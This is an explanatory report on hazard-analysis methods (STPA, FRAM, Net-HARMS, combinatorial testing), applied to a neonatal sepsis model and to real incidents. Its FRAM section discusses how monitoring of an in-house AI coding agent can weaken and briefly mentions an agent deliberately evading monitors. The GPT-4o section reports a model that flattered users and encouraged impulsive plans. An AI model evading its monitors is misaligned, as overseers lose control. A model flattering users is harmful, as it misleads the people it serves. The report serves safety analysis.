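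PHASE adds scenarios in which safeguards fail to keep up with retraining or wider use. The sepsis model was trained on data from infants born at 32 weeks or earlier. If the ward began using it for infants born at 35 weeks, the published results would not cover those infants, even though the software had not changed. If the developers retrained the model on newer records, an alarm threshold chosen for the old model might produce too many alarms or too few. An analyst has to write such scenarios about a future version of the product and [revisit them when that version arrives](#).

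### A combined scenario in full

Rismani and colleagues give an example of a data gap combined with a user's misunderstanding, but they don't develop it into a full scenario. They say the gap could show up as a missing feedback link between the data team and the model team. The rest is easy to fill in with some invented details.

Suppose the hospital buys devices that adjust an infant's oxygen supply automatically. The devices hold the oxygen level steady, which hides some of the dips that the model relies on. A few infants in the old records had been on an early version of the device, and the data team removed their records because their readings looked unlike the others'. This was ordinary data cleaning, and the team recorded it in its own notes.

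The model team received the finished dataset without the notes. Nobody had set up a way for the data team to report what it had left out, or for the model team to ask. The model team therefore believed the data represented all very premature infants on the ward, and did not restrict the model's use.

One night, an infant on a new device develops sepsis. At two o'clock the infant's score crosses the threshold and the alarm sounds. By three the device has corrected the oxygen level, the score has dropped and the alarm has stopped. The lower score means only that the latest readings resemble those of healthy infants in the old records, but the doctor takes it to mean that the infant has recovered. The doctor doesn't order a blood culture until noon, when the infant is visibly ill, and treatment begins too late to prevent lasting injury.

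The entry in the analysis would start from the unsafe action, "the doctor orders a blood culture too late when an infant has early sepsis", and work backwards. The doctor believed the infant had recovered because the alarm had stopped and the doctor didn't know what that meant. The alarm had stopped because the model's training data included no infants on such devices. The developers had not restricted the model's use because they had no feedback link through which to learn about the gap. The hazard is a late diagnosis, and the loss is the infant's health.

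Each omission looks minor, and the team responsible could reasonably have thought it harmless, but correcting any one of them would probably have prevented the injury. If the data had included those infants, the model might have kept the alarm on. With a feedback link, the developers could have warned the ward not to rely on the model for infants on the device. A doctor who understood the alarm would have ordered the test at two o'clock.

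### Why an accuracy audit would pass

An auditor who tests only the model will use the records the data team supplied. Those records contain no infants on the device, so the auditor's figure, though correct for the infants in the records, does not cover those on the device.

Even if the data team had kept those records, they would hardly have affected the result. Suppose the test records include 500 infected infants, ten of them on the device, and the model detects half of the infections in infants who are not on the device but only a tenth in those who are. It detects 245 infections in the first group and 1 in the second, or 49.2% overall, which passes a requirement of 45%. The hospital then expands use of the device to half of its infants. Of the next 500 infections, the model detects 125 plus 25, or 30%, which is below the requirement even though the audit was accurate when it was done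 and the model has not changed since.

A fairness audit would probably miss the problem as well. Auditors usually compare groups such as boys and girls, and few would think to compare infants by their oxygen equipment unless someone from the ward suggested it. An auditor who made that comparison, with enough infants on the device, would find the gap without using STPA. But neither kind of audit examines how the doctor interprets the alarms. At the alarm limit the developers chose, the published model gives no early warning for up to 53% of infections, so a doctor who assumes that no alarm means no infection will sometimes be wrong even when the model performs as well as published.

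Testing at another time or in another hospital gives some protection against such gaps, but sepsis models are rarely tested this way. *Validation of three late-onset sepsis prediction models* notes that independent validation is scarce and reports testing three models on 49 infants, 12 of whom had sepsis. With so few infections, each one detected or missed changes the detection rate by about eight percentage points. A weakness that affected only infants on one type of device would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

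### From scenarios to safety requirements

The analyst finally turns the findings into requirements. For an unsafe control action, Leveson and Thomas recommend inverting it. "The doctor orders a blood culture too late when an infant has early sepsis" becomes "the doctor must order a blood culture within a set time when an infant has early sepsis." The doctor can't follow this requirement alone, because the doctor doesn't yet know which infants have sepsis. The rest of the system has to make it possible, and the loss scenario gives the analyst an idea of how.

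Rismani and colleagues describe technical, institutional and regulatory requirements but leave the drafting of them outside their guideline. The combined scenario would suggest at least these:

- The data team must give the model team a list of the infants it excluded and the reasons.
- The model team must state which infants and equipment the model has been tested on, and the ward's screen must show a warning for any others.
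- The screen must keep an alarm visible until a doctor has recorded a decision about it, even if the score falls.
- The hospital must tell the model team before it introduces equipment that affects heart rate or oxygen readings, and the team must retest the model.

Meeting any one of these requirements might break the chain of events, but several are still worth having because the scenario arose from people relying on one another's safeguards. The requirements can also cause harm. An alarm that stays on the screen until someone deals with it adds to a doctor's workload, and on a busy ward it could bring back the alarm fatigue that the developers tried to avoid with their limit of three a day. The analyst should therefore add the new requirements to the control structure and repeat the steps. [Who should be answerable for each requirement](#) is a separate question.

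### One action at a time

Writing the combined scenario required already knowing which three problems to combine. The procedure would not have led an analyst to them automatically, mainly because of how analysts fill in the table of unsafe control actions.

Analysts take one control action at a time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes checking the four unsafe situations "for every control action", without looking for causes at that stage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the same procedure and adds that the analyst then goes through the control loop separately for each unsafe action. This makes STPA manageable because no analyst has to examine every combination of the 33 unsafe actions in the sepsis study.

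A single row can still hold more than one problem, because the context may include several conditions. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) gives each control action its own context table, in which the analyst judges whether the action is hazardous in each context. Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 contexts to judge. If "the infant is on an automatic oxygen device" were one of the conditions, an analyst could record that a missing alarm is hazardous for an infected infant on the device. So the table can capture one unsafe action under an unusual combination of conditions, if somebody thought of those conditions. But no row combines the data team's exclusion, the model team's ignorance of it and the doctor's mistake, because these involve three different controllers.

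Unsafe actions by different controllers can be connected only in a loss scenario. There, an analyst may name one controller's unsafe action as the cause of another's, and could in principle follow the chain from the doctor back to the data team. This is difficult in the sepsis study because the dataset enters the model team's diagram as an input, so the table for that boundary has no entry for it, and the data team's decisions are in another diagram. The analyst has to notice that a horizontal arrow in one diagram leads to unsafe actions in another.

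An analyst can also easily stop too early, because "The doctor doesn't understand the alarm" looks like a finished entry and there may be dozens more to write. Rismani and colleagues estimate that analysts can easily find two to five scenarios for each unsafe action, which would mean 66 to 165 for the sepsis system. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is listing individual causes instead of scenarios, which leads the analyst to overlook combinations of causes and reduces the analysis to something like FMEA.

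Some of the PHASE case studies come close to this mistake. For the insulin pump, the loss scenarios include single causes such as a faulty glucose sensor, a badly designed reward function for the learning algorithm, and physical damage to the pump or its tubes. The sepsis scenarios are richer. One, about alarm fatigue, links the system's behaviour to the doctors' over time. In another, developers test the model under idealised conditions, which affects how far people trust its output. But none of the scenarios combines a data gap with a misunderstanding, which is how the paper explains combined harms. The paper shows that an analyst can write such a case down in PHASE, but not that an analyst following the steps would find it.

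### Limits the authors acknowledge

Rismani and colleagues say that PHASE inherits several limitations from STPA. Analysts have to describe every relationship as control and feedback, which suits machines better than groups of people. Shared decision-making and social influence, for example, are difficult to represent. On the sepsis ward, a nurse might remark that the alarm has been going off all night, which might lead the doctor to discount the next one. The remark is not an instruction to the doctor, and it is not quite feedback from the warning system. The published diagrams could not show it at all, because they leave out nurses and parents for simplicity.

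The results also depend on the analyst, who decides what counts as a loss, where the boundaries go and which people to include. The method is flexible enough that one analyst may include a hospital's purchasing department while another leaves it out. The authors suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists, and they want industry standards for what a good PHASE analysis should contain. They also caution that three case studies can't represent all AI systems. How much those cases show depends partly on how the authors [developed and tested the guideline](#).

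Finally, the analysis takes time and expertise. Thomas estimates that proper STPA training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. In the PHASE paper's analysis of the image generator, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each boundary, after already interviewing experts and running a workshop with artists. The guideline includes templates and a worked example to help, but users still need to know the product and be comfortable thinking in terms of control. A company could save time by giving each of the three boundaries to a different analyst, but in the sepsis example, each analyst would have only one piece of the combined scenario, and someone would still have to put the pieces together.

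## Methods that search for combinations directly

An analyst using STPA usually comes across combinations late, while explaining a single unsafe action. Four other methods search for combinations directly. They differ in what they combine: the actions of several controllers, everyday variations in how people work, the risks of separate tasks, or the settings of a piece of software.

### Several controllers at once

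At MIT, Andrew Kopeikin extended STPA to cover teams, including teams of people and machines. In his version, STPA-Teaming, each row of the table records what every controller does, not just one. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of two controllers that can each take the same two actions. Each controller may or may not take each action, so the table has 2⁴ = 16 rows. For each row, the analyst asks when that combination would be hazardous. Another table covers order, such as one controller starting an action before the other has finished a different one.

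Suppose a day doctor and a night doctor on the sepsis ward can each order a blood culture and start antibiotics for an infant. In one row, neither orders the culture, because the day doctor leaves it for the night doctor, who assumes it has been done. Either omission would be harmless if the other doctor had acted. In another row, both start antibiotics and the infant gets a double dose. In the table for the sequence of actions, one doctor starts antibiotics before the other takes blood, which can make the test miss the infection. An analyst using ordinary STPA could find all three problems, but only if they remembered to treat the other doctor as part of the context.

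The table grows quickly. Three controllers with three actions each produce 512 rows, and four with four produce 65,536. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 thesis, manages this with an algorithm based on abstraction, which leaves out detail until it matters. For the two doctors, an analyst could begin with four rows by asking only whether anyone orders the culture and whether anyone starts antibiotics. If "nobody orders the culture" is hazardous, the analyst has found the gap without working out who should have ordered it. A row needs to be split by doctor only where it matters who acts or how many do. Before dismissing a row, the analyst has to check for overlaps as well as gaps, because "someone starts antibiotics" looks safe but includes the double dose.

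Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, used it on aircraft that must keep a laser link between them, and found coordination flaws as well as failures of single components. These results are encouraging, though a second analysis of any system will probably find something the first missed.

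STPA-Teaming is less suited to the combined scenario with the oxygen device. The method is designed for controllers that share a process, like the two doctors treating the same infant. In the combined scenario, the data team works on a dataset, the model team on a model and the doctor on an infant, and the published analysis puts them in three separate diagrams. An analyst would have to redraw them as one team before any row could combine their actions, and an analyst who does that probably already suspects a connection.

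### Everyday variation

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel first described the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in 2004. An analyst using it looks at how work normally varies, without assuming that anything fails. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* explains that people never have enough time or information, so they adjust what they do, and these adjustments are always approximate. The resulting variation is rarely large enough to cause an accident by itself, but variations in several activities can combine and have a disproportionately large effect.

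The analyst starts by listing the activities, which FRAM calls functions, and describes each by up to six aspects:

- its input and its output;
- the preconditions that must hold before it starts;
- the resources it uses up;
- the controls that regulate it;
- the time limits on it.

One function's output may be another's input, resource or control, and variation spreads along these links. The analyst describes how each function varies in practice, looks for variations that could reinforce each other, and suggests ways to damp them.

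The clearest recent application to AI is in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), which studies an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The paper reconstructs a generic company of this kind from public documents. The analysis uses six functions. A developer sets a task, the agent writes the code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team examines the agent's sessions. The other two functions supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies.

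Drawing the links showed that the policies affect all four working functions at once. They determine the agent's permissions, the amount of review and the threshold for alerts. The monitoring team also examines sessions only after they end, so its risk score may arrive after the reviewers have accepted the code.

From such features the researchers derived four patterns in which each function stays within acceptable limits while the whole becomes less safe:

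- **Correlated drift.** Staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the review requirements the same while the number of changes grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and weaken control.
- **A change of model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, while the monitoring remains tuned to the old one.
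- **A saturated codebase.** The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests come to share it.
- **Anchored review.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and so tend to confirm what it meant to do instead of judging the code independently. This can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

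Correlated drift, in which several safeguards weaken together, is Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary in a new setting. If four independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases, one dangerous case in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate doubles to 20%, which a team might still tolerate, 16 in 10,000 get through.

Nobody has confirmed that these patterns occur. FRAM is meant for work as people actually do it, which an analyst has to observe, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. They used a language model to suggest links and candidate patterns, and they discarded two patterns, one as unrealistic and the other as ordinary software quality management. They also had to override FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because AI agents vary a lot. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under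 imperfect conditions, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

FRAM also gives the analyst no fixed rule for choosing which variations to combine. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) advises against using FRAM without knowing its theory, and also recommends practical experience.

### One task's risk meets another task

Dallat, Salmon and Goode developed Net-HARMS (the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) for organisations that take groups on outdoor trips. In *Injury in the Wild*, Dallat and Salmon (2017) reviewed four risk assessments from such organisations. The assessments listed 77 hazards, mostly things like burns, falls, bad weather and sharks. Accident investigations, by contrast, repeatedly found causes in planning and management.

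An analyst using Net-HARMS first breaks the whole operation into tasks. A five-day rafting and camping trip had 54, from establishing the need for the trip to reconciling the budget afterwards. The analyst then checks each task against a fixed list of ways it could go wrong, such as happening too late, not happening, or being done badly. One task risk for the trip is that the organisers brief the staff late, perhaps on the bus.

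So far this resembles FMEA, with tasks in place of components. It differs in the next stage, when the analyst connects related tasks in a network and looks for emergent risks, which arise when one task's risk affects another task. Hutchinson's *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, a summary of the original study, explains that the analyst takes a risk in one task and asks what it would do to a linked task. For example, if organisers brief the staff late, a leader responding to an emergency might not know who is carrying the adrenaline pens. An emergent risk needs its own safeguard, such as a rule that every leader carries a pen, because the safeguards against late briefings may fail.

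The study found about 235 task risks and 1,363 emergent ones. Of the emergent risks, 1,131 came from designing, planning and reviewing the trip and 232 from running it. This supports the argument for looking beyond the people at the scene, though the count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the tasks and how many links they draw.

Dallat and colleagues compared Net-HARMS predictions with 351 incident reports. The method had identified 115 of the 119 contributing factors in the reports, but 1,476 of its predictions matched nothing in them. The high hit rate is less impressive given that the method made about 1,600 predictions. Some of the unmatched risks may be real ones that have not hurt anyone yet, as the researchers argue, and the reports contained few management-level factors to match. More importantly for accumulated harms, the comparison was with a list of separate factors.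 Finding "late briefing" and "poor emergency response" on that list doesn't show that the method predicted how the two would combine. The result also depends on who does the analysis. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, found that individuals did poorly but their pooled results were much better.

For the benefits assistant, an analyst could start from a late refresh of the stored rules and ask how it affects the task of displaying answers on phones. This would reveal the outdated answer without a link. But the question covers only two tasks at a time, and the harm has three conditions. The analyst would find the harm only by carrying an emergent risk forward to a further task, or by already having the change in the law in mind.

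Salmon has also worked on AI, though with a different method. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) studied an imagined AI system for managing road traffic.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

In combinatorial testing, engineers run the product, whereas the other three methods produce lists of things that might go wrong. The engineers choose the factors that might matter, such as the type of phone or the language, and the values each can take. An algorithm then finds a small set of tests in which every pair of values, or every triple, appears at least once. The set can be small because each test covers many combinations. One test of a product with ten on/off settings covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Six well-chosen tests cover every pair, and 13 cover every triple, compared with 1,024 tests for every full combination. The number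 of tests grows slowly with the number of settings, and eight are enough to cover every pair among 35 on/off settings. It grows much faster with the number of values per setting and with the size of the combinations.

The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from failure records. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single factor triggered 29% to 68% of the failures, one or two factors accounted for 70% to 97%, and up to three for 89% to 99%. No failure needed more than six factors. These figures include only failures that somebody noticed and explained, which is less likely to happen with a failure that needs eight factors.

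The benefits assistant shows what testing only pairs can miss. Suppose a test passes if the claimant can find the right deadline, either from the answer or through the link. These four tests include every pair of values:

| Stored copy | Link | Law since the last refresh | Can the claimant find the right date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Missing | Unchanged | Yes, the old copy is still right |
| Old | Shown | Changed | Yes, through the link |
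| Current | Missing | Changed | Yes, the copy has the new date |
| Current | Shown | Unchanged | Yes |

A "current" copy is one that the office has corrected by hand between refreshes. All four tests pass, but the claimant is still misled when the copy is old, the link is missing and the law has changed. A test set that covered every three-way combination would include that case if the testers had thought of the law as a factor.

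The NIST results probably don't carry over to learned models without changes. In ordinary software, a failure often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code, which may explain why so few factors matter. A language model's answer depends on all the words in the prompt together, and there is no natural list of settings to vary. The model may also answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a harmful combination produces a bad answer 2% of the time, testers would need to run it about 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Repeating all 13 tests that often would take 1,937 runs, which is practical if a program can judge the answers but a lot of work for people.

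The method suits the product around the model better than the model itself, because the product has settings, such as the filter's version or whether it shows a link. The method can also help with training data. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) compares datasets by the combinations of features that appear in one but not in the other. Comparing the training data with the sepsis ward's records in this way could show that the training data lacked infants on the oxygen device, as long as both recorded the device.

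### Choosing between them

| Method | What it requires | How the work grows | Accumulation it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA-Teaming | A control structure with several controllers sharing a process | Doubles with each action added for one controller, before abstraction | Issues that interact at one moment |
| FRAM | A description of everyday work, preferably from observation | With the functions and links; the analyst decides how many variations to combine | Successive changes, and some interacting issues |
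| Net-HARMS | A breakdown of all tasks and the links between them | With the number of risks and the number of linked tasks | Interacting issues, two tasks at a time |
| Combinatorial testing | A product to run, a list of settings, and a way to judge each result | Slowly with more settings, quickly with larger combinations | Interacting issues among known settings |

FRAM is useful for successive changes because an analyst can describe several safeguards weakening together before anyone knows which change will matter. Combinatorial testing can also help, because a team can rerun the same small set of tests after every update and compare the results with the original standard.

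None of the four methods is much use for one small harm repeated over many people. Analysts using Net-HARMS can rate each risk's likelihood as low, medium or high, but these ratings are too coarse to predict the total harm. Developers can run repeated tests to estimate how often a given combination produces a bad answer, but they would still need to know how many people encounter that combination.

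Of the four methods, only testing can show that a combination causes trouble, but the testers have to know which factors to vary. Working back from a hazard can identify those factors. In the benefits office, the age of the copy, the link and the law have only eight combinations, so the testers could test them all.

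## What reports of real incidents show

The combined failures described so far were either hypothetical or came from older industries. Reports on four incidents at technology companies are detailed enough to show the separate problems, the checks that missed them and how the overall failure was discovered. In three of the reports, a company describes its own mistakes. Independent accident investigators wrote the fourth.

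Readers of an incident report already know the outcome, which makes it look more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias favours every method of hazard analysis, because almost any method seems able to find a problem whose location is known. A fairer test would use only what people knew before the harm. It would establish whether a question the analyst asks about every product would have revealed the problem, and what else that question would have turned up.

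Even the starting point of an incident is partly a choice. In an article for USENIX, a computing systems association, engineers at Google ask when an outage begins. It could begin when the servers go offline, when someone changes a limit, when someone introduces the bug, or when the company first automates the maintenance work. Each answer suggests a different thing somebody should have foreseen.

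### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

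OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

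Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 4 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer is still 6 points ahead after any one change and 2 points ahead after any two, but all three put it 2 points behind, and training starts to reward flattery. Someone who tested the changes singly or in pairs would see the model still preferring frank answers.

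The real changes may not have worked like this. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe retraining the model with each change left out in turn. One change, perhaps the new feedback signal, may have caused most of the harm.

OpenAI tested the combined model, not only its parts. The results of its usual evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. Two days after the rollout finished, early use and user feedback had made the sycophancy clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring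 the previous version on Monday.

An analyst working beforehand would have needed to list "the model agrees with users when it should not" as a hazard and require a launch test for it, but not to predict how the changes would interact. OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. With that hazard listed, the analyst could also have asked what was restraining sycophancy during training and required a new test whenever anyone added a reward signal.

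This was achievable, but sycophancy stands out now because it is what went wrong. In April 2025 it was one of many behaviours that a launch test might have covered, and each test would have needed an agreed limit, since earlier versions were presumably somewhat sycophantic too. The testers' unease is also hard to judge. OpenAI now thinks it should have paid closer attention to it, but doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had felt that way every time, their unease would have been a poor reason to stop this update.

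### Three problems in Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began to complain that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each of which was supposed to improve the product:

| Change | In effect | Reason for it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits that made the program seem frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
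| Clearing old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug kept clearing it at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A new model that wrote too much | Coding quality fell |

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days. The third began six days after Anthropic fixed the second, so nobody could have been affected by all three at once. Each change also caused harm on its own. So these were mostly separate harms rather than an accumulated one, although they looked like one broad decline.

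The overlap mattered mainly because it hid the causes. Different users had different problems at different times. Some complained that the agent was less capable, some that it was forgetful and repetitive, and some that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic thinks this last problem was a side effect of the bug. The company started investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback.

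Some changes did combine, on a smaller scale. The instruction to write less hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the agent's instructions. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. As a result, Anthropic's engineers missed the bug even when they tested the version that customers had.

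The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and the whole program, and everyday use by staff. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only later, when engineers removed the agent's instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. A drop that small is easy to miss because telling an 80% success rate from a 77% one takes roughly 2,900 independent tasks for each version, if testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

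STPA could have helped with the bug. An analyst would have asked when the action "clear the old reasoning" could be unsafe, and an obvious answer is in the middle of a task. That answer leads to a requirement and then a test, in which someone leaves a session idle for an hour and then works in it for several turns. The analyst would not need to predict the coding error. But clearing old reasoning was one small efficiency measure in a product that changes constantly, and a team would have to be willing to analyze every such measure this way.

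Anthropic ran one test of whether it could have caught the bug earlier, in which engineers had two of the company's models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is better evidence than a person's belief that they would have noticed the bug, but the engineers already knew which change to examine. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on harmless changes. It also didn't release Opus 4.7 until three weeks after the bug.

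The interactions were clearer in a similar episode the previous summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread load between servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests, twenty times the original share. A reviewer who saw only the original fault or only the routine change would not have thought it serious.

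That same week, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word. They removed a workaround from the previous December because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause of the old error. The workaround had also been hiding a worse bug that nobody knew about. An analyst could hardly have listed that bug in advance. A more realistic safeguard would be to require a new test whenever engineers remove a workaround. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably.

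### Google's quota outage

The third incident is the clearest case of a hazard that was present long before the loss, although it did not begin in an AI model. Google limits how much computing capacity each of its internal services may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the rightsizer lowers the quota.

According to USENIX, in 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low. It worked as designed and calculated a quota well below the service's actual usage. As a safeguard, Google's system held every reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if the quota was wrong, but it never notified anyone of the pending reduction. When the hold ended, the system applied the new quota, and a significant outage followed.

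Google's explanation of a December 2020 outage, quoted by SecurityWeek, is so similar that it may concern the same event. In October, engineers had registered the service that handles users' identities with a new quota system. They left parts of the old system in place, which reported the service's usage as zero. A grace period postponed the effect. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but none for a single service with a reported load of zero. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), people lost access to Gmail, YouTube and Google's cloud services for about an hour when the new quota took effect on 14 December. The loss was obvious at once, but nobody had noticed the hazard for at least six weeks beforehand.

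An analyst could have approached this in two ways. The first is to ask how the rightsizer might set a quota too low, which would lead the analyst to the usage figure. Google's engineers, who have since taken up STPA, write that this scenario "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the rightsizer. They don't say whether they did that analysis before or after the outage, which matters because a scenario is easier to spot once it has happened.

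The other way is to ask about the safeguard. The delay works only if a person steps in, so the analyst would ask who that person is and how they would learn of a pending reduction. In this case, they would not have learned of it. This finding depends much less on hindsight, because an analyst should ask the same question about any safeguard that relies on a person, and doesn't have to guess why a usage figure might be wrong. The obvious remedy is to send notices, but if Google sent one for every pending reduction, engineers might soon ignore them all, so the notices would have to be limited to large cuts or critical services.

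A similar delay preceded the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* describes new quota checks that Google rolled out two weeks earlier, on 29 May. The code was inactive at first.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The technology is long out of date, but none of the companies' own reports is nearly as thorough as NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the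 last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", partly in the car's path, and the system plans to steer around her |
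| 1.2 | The system detects an emergency and holds back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Several design decisions had contributed. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The engineers had added the one-second pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. If the hardest braking they permitted could not prevent a collision, the system did not use it to reduce the impact.

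Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and the change let the company run more cars with the same staff.

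Each of these decisions had a reason, and each made the operator more important. That evening, a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. The system did not warn her when the one-second pause began. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

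There were many reassuring signs before the crash. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The operator had passed a three-week training course, completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received an award for her performance. She had inspected the car that day, and the driving system reported no faults during the trip. No pedestrian had been injured on that stretch of road in the previous ten years.

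By early 2018, Uber had records showing that its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its training covered such encounters. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. An analyst who knew both facts could not have treated the operator as a reliable last defence. In an STPA, "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" would have stayed in the table even with an operator on board, and the analyst would then have asked how the operator would know that the car was not going to brake.

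There is some evidence that changing one decision would have been enough. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these figures are probably too favourable. However, a closed-track test also found that a standard car of this model would avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

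The engineers' worry about false alarms was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but a car that often brakes hard for nothing will be hit from behind more often. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45. An analyst recommending its removal in 2018 would have had to show that this wouldn't just replace one kind of crash with another. Restoring the second operator would have been easier to defend. The analyst could not have said when a death would happen, but after 50,000 trips could have reported accurately that the car depended on an operator who might not be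 looking.

### What incident datasets can record

These four incidents show that problems in different parts of a system can combine, and that people can mistake separate problems for a combined one. They can't show how often either happens, because only incidents with detailed reports about several problems were suitable. Researchers have assembled much larger collections of incidents, but the rules used to code the incidents largely determine what researchers can find in them.

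In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children. They gave each incident one primary failure mode, the one most directly involved in the harm. In 779 incidents (59%), this was a human, organisational or contextual failure, such as using a system where it broke the norms for dealing with children. Only 196 (15%) were primarily technical failures of the model. This supports looking beyond the model, but the labelling rule means that no incident in the dataset has two failure modes.

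The rule leaves contributing failures out of the counts, even when they make the harm worse. In one of the researchers' worked cases, from 2025, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure. They attribute the severity of the harm to a procedure that let police respond before anyone had confirmed the alarm, but the counts omit the missing confirmation because it is a contributing failure. Someone who used only the counts would conclude that the school needed a better detector.

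Jiao and colleagues write that severe harms to children usually have several causes, but acknowledge that they illustrate this with cases and have not measured it. They also treat their findings on failure modes as provisional because the coders' agreement was only moderate (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The coders may have disagreed partly because they had to choose one cause for incidents that had several.

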